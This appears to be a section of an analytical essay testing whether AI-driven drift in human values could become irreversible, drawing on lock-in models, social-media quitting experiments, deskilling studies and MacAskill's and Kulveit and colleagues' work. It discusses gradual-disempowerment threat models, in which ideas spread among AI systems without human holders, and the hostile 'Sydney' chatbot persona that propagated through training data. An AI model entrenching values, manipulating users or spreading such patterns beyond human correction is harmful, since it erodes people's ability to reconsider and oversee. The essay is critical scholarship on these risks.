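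Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than any of these. They would bar companies from designing humanlike chatbots with the aim of replacing people's social contact, controlling their minds or making them dependent. A government that protects its citizens' values from companies may well also want to promote its own, and the draft rules called for training data in keeping with "core socialist values".

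## Whether there is a point of no return

Laws against manipulation can only help while people still want protection. Hershock compares his singularity to a black hole, which implies that people will have stopped wanting protection by then. But he conflates three ideas about change. The word "singularity" suggests change that speeds up, his fear of living at 65 with the values he had at 16 is about values that stop changing, and the black hole is about change that nobody can undo.

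Each of these can happen without the others. House prices in a bubble rise faster and faster, and then fall. A chess club may keep the same rules for eighty years, although its members could amend them at any annual meeting. Of the three, only English has passed a point of no return, because nobody could get England to speak Old English again, even though the language has never stopped changing.

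### A gap that reflection can close

An invented model shows what a point of no return would require. Let $d$ be the gap between what Owen wants and what he would want on reflection. In each period, the app widens the gap by a share $g$, and then reflection closes a share $c$ of it, so the next gap is

$$d\,(1+g)(1-c)$$

Suppose $g$ is 0.10 and $c$ is 0.15, because Owen still argues with his sister and thinks things over at his workbench. The gap is then multiplied by 0.935 each period, so it shrinks. If he comes to rely on the app for advice and $c$ falls to 0.05, the gap is multiplied by 1.045. It doubles in about 16 periods, and each increase is larger than the last.

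Owen can still reverse this process, even though it looks like a runaway one. If he returns to his old habits and $c$ goes back to 0.15, the gap starts to shrink at once, and eleven periods are enough to undo the sixteen periods of growth. So evidence that a change is speeding up doesn't show that it is permanent.

For a point of no return, reflection has to get weaker *because* the gap has grown. Perhaps the more Owen buys, the less he sees of people who would question it. Suppose the gap is measured in points, and $c = 0.15 - 0.002d$ until it reaches zero:

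| Gap now | Share that reflection closes | Next gap if he keeps the app | Next gap if he deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| 25 | 10% | 24.8 | 22.5 |
| 35 | 8% | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| 75 | 0% | 82.5 | 75 |

The gap now has a tipping point at about 29.5, below which Owen recovers even while using the app. Above it, he gets steadily worse, so if one bad month pushed the gap from 25 to 35, he would keep getting worse after the month ended. He would still recover if he deleted the app, or if someone persuaded him to. Deleting it is no longer enough once the gap reaches 75, though even then his sister might get him thinking again.

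The model assumes that there is a fact about what Owen would want on reflection, which is doubtful in cases like Ruth's. It also doesn't show whether real people have a tipping point. To show that they do, we would need evidence that people's ability to reconsider declines as their values drift and doesn't recover.

### A loop between people and a chatbot

The closest formal work concerns beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and ask when a chatbot that learns from its users could cause it. In their model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes her own observations, which are noisy but right on average, and consults a chatbot whose estimate is based on everyone's beliefs.

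The trouble is that she treats the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told it. She therefore counts her own opinion twice, reports it back with more confidence, and the chatbot passes that confidence on to everyone else. Let $N$ be the number of people plus the chatbot, $\lambda_1$ the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will never settle on the truth if

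$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Above this threshold, the echo of old opinions grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so the new observations count for less and less. This is a version of Owen's problem, in which being wrong weakens the means of correcting the error. Below the threshold, the echo fades and everyone eventually gets the right answer.

Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, because with a hundred people it takes only weights above 0.1. They do note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. If the chatbot averages the opinions of a hundred people, each gets a weight of 0.01, and the left-hand side equals $\lambda_2$. Lock-in then requires people to trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves. The equations also allow lock-in to be reversed. If people later trusted the chatbot little enough to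 bring the group back below the threshold, the echo would fade and their own observations would correct their beliefs.

The model also includes a true answer that people can miss, but many questions about values may not have one. To study something closer to values, Qiu and colleagues simulated discussions of four opinions from a Reddit forum, such as that population decline will be good for future generations. A small language model played both 100 people and an authority that summarised their views and reported the summary back to them. Over 200 rounds, the group's views converged near one extreme or the other on all four topics.

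Real people might not behave like the simulated people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics. None of the models could reproduce the participants' initial opinions, or how participants changed their minds when the model had to make up the initial opinion. Qiu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by taking the initial opinions from Reddit. But their simulated people talked only to the authority and never saw new evidence, so they had few chances to correct one another.

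Qiu and colleagues also examined about 838,000 real conversations from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT for a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. Over the year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. They also checked whether the trend bent suddenly when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since the newer version had learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could test. Among the most active users, six measures of variety all pointed to a decline after the switches, but only two were statistically significant.

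Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety dropped and call the evidence preliminary. A new version of the chatbot might attract people with different tasks, for example. People may also write to a chatbot about fewer things while still caring about as many as before. A drop that lasts some months doesn't show whether variety could recover.

### What happens when people quit

Experiments on quitting social media test recovery more directly. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Participants spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news but were less politically polarised, and they reported somewhat greater well-being. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook much less than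 before and valued it less.

After a month away from Facebook, people could compare life with and without it, and many changed what they did. The change lasted for a while without anyone paying them to keep it up. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary users are already trapped.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, ran a longer experiment with about 2,000 American adults. For three weeks, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, the effect faded gradually, as we would expect of a habit. Six weeks later, use was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, about a fifth of the original reduction.

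Another group got a tool for setting their own daily time limits. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89 percent did, and their use fell by 16 percent over twelve weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. These people could evidently still judge how they were spending their time and act on that judgement, though they needed help. In Owen's model, their $c$ was well above zero.

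In a 2026 summary of the experiment, the three economists report that the paid group's well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction, while changes in happiness, anxiety and depression weren't significant. Hershock's argument depends on attention, so it is encouraging that some attention seems to return within weeks.

The results are less reassuring about people who see nothing to correct. About 42 percent of the participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. Most of them may have been content, but anyone who had lost the standard they needed to object would have given the same answer. The experiment also measured habits and moods rather than values, and its participants were adult volunteers, with an average age of 34, who cut down for six weeks at most.

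Some effects last only because nobody reverses them. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who kept following the same accounts after the algorithm was turned off could have unfollowed them in a few minutes. A change like this may last for years without being irreversible.

### Skills that fade with disuse

If relying on AI weakens people's judgement, giving up AI may not restore it quickly. There is some evidence of lost skill, but it comes from medicine and mathematics rather than ethics.

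In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In the months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one of the growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without the AI. The doctors may have become less watchful because they had got used to the AI's help. But the researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so the patients or the workload may have changed too.

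Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved far more practice problems than those who had no chatbot, but did 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without it. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers, largely avoided this harm. The harm therefore depended on the chatbot's design, as Hershock would expect.

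Neither study followed people long enough to see whether the skill came back. A doctor who goes back to working without AI would probably improve with practice, and a student can study for the next exam. Moral judgement may be harder to recover, because people don't take exams in it and so may not notice that they have become worse. This is a reason to look for such a loss, but it isn't evidence that one has happened.

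A skill can also disappear because people stop learning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for firms and individuals investing less in human abilities that they expect machines to take over. A generation that never learned to argue about how to live would have no old habit to go back to. Kulveit and colleagues infer this disinvestment from economic incentives and don't measure it.

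### Values that no longer need people

The best-known argument about permanent values is in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. He uses "value lock-in" to mean an event that makes one set of values last for an extremely long time. He thinks advanced AI could cause this because software doesn't age. A ruler could build his values into AI systems that enforced them, and exact copies of those systems could keep enforcing them long after his death. MacAskill would be worried even if the values seemed good, because every earlier generation was wrong about something important. Hershock shares this worry.

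But a feed poses a different danger. MacAskill's ruler wants to preserve a particular set of values and has the power to suppress the others. A company that maximises minutes watched doesn't mind what Owen values as long as he keeps watching, and it will drop the bicycle videos as soon as something else keeps him watching longer.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a point of no return could be reached without a ruler. They observe that values, customs and ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. This has limited how harmful a culture could become, because one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. The Shakers, for example, forbade sex and dwindled from several thousand members to a handful. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an idea would no longer need human followers, and this limit would disappear.

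Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as their example of a pattern that machines help to spread. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and some of those models easily fall into the same behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. Companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent this behaviour, so people can still correct such patterns.

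The argument applies only partly to commercial systems, because they still need human customers. A company whose feed ruined all its users would lose its audience for advertisements. This protection is weak, however, because the company can keep making money from Owen as long as he is alive and solvent, even if he isn't thoughtful.

### Whether people would push back

One objection to the idea of a point of no return is that societies have revised deeply entrenched values before. Confucianism was China's official doctrine for most of two thousand years but lost that position in the early twentieth century. Slavery was normal across much of the world for even longer before it was abolished. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier systems, however bad, still depended on people, who could refuse to work, fight or believe. MacAskill argues that abolition was far from inevitable.

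The reply about dependence is good if AI replaces people throughout society. It gives Hershock's argument much less support, because he thinks the collapse could come from systems like today's, which depend on people for both money and data. The history of slavery also suggests that a society doesn't need its most compromised members to reform themselves. Enslaved people never accepted their owners' values, and their resistance helped end slavery.

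In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more generally that forecasts of gradual decline, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows the decline, such as protest, political conflict and people's tendency to resist when they feel their freedom is threatened. Hollywood's writers, for instance, went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička expects such reactions to send different countries down different paths, and perhaps to reverse some of the changes.

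The best reply is that people usually rebel over a harm they can feel. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, were defending their livelihoods. Someone whose values have changed to suit an app has no such grievance. Jedlička also grants that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, and he expects many people whose jobs depend on AI to defend it.

People have begun to resist the attention economy. In March 2026, Meta and Google were held liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, in one of thousands of American lawsuits. Many people who object to these platforms use them every day, which suggests that daily use hasn't stopped them from judging what the platforms do to them.

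New generations also revise values. In 1958, 4 percent of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between black and white people, and in 2021, 94 percent did. Some people had changed their minds, but many who disapproved in 1958 had died by 2021, and their grandchildren saw the matter differently. In Owen's model, a child starts with her own gap, and if it starts at 10, she recovers even if her father never did.

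Hershock could answer that the systems will reach children before they have learned to reflect, so the gap starts at 35. MacAskill could add that AI systems with fixed values would have no children to disagree with them. Both replies are possible, but today's evidence is not enough to support either. Children do encounter apps early, but they also spend time with parents, teachers and one another, and companies that sell to the young have usually profited by helping them differ from their parents.

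### A forecast that could fail

The hardest objection to answer is that Hershock names no measurable threshold. If people are still arguing about their values in 2040, he can say that the singularity is a little further off. If they have stopped arguing, he can say that it has arrived, but someone else could say that they finally agree.

One reply is that it would be foolish to wait for proof of an irreversible loss. That is reasonable when there is some sign of the loss, but without one, the same reasoning would count against any technology that somebody believed had a hidden threshold.

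A better reply is to make the forecast testable. Ecologists who study lakes and forests have found that a system close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which can serve as a warning. Owen's model behaves the same way. With $g$ at 0.10, the gap halves in about ten periods when $c$ is fixed at 0.15, but in 69 periods when $c$ is fixed at 0.10. Researchers could therefore look for slowing recovery without knowing where the threshold is.

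They could ask a random selection of users to give up their feeds or chatbots for two months, and measure how quickly the participants got better at concentrating and at answering a challenge to their values. They would repeat this every few years with new participants of the same ages. Hershock's forecast would become more credible if recovery got slower, and slowed most among people who had used these systems since childhood, and less credible if people recovered as quickly each time. Even on his timetable, there is time to make several of these comparisons before 2040.
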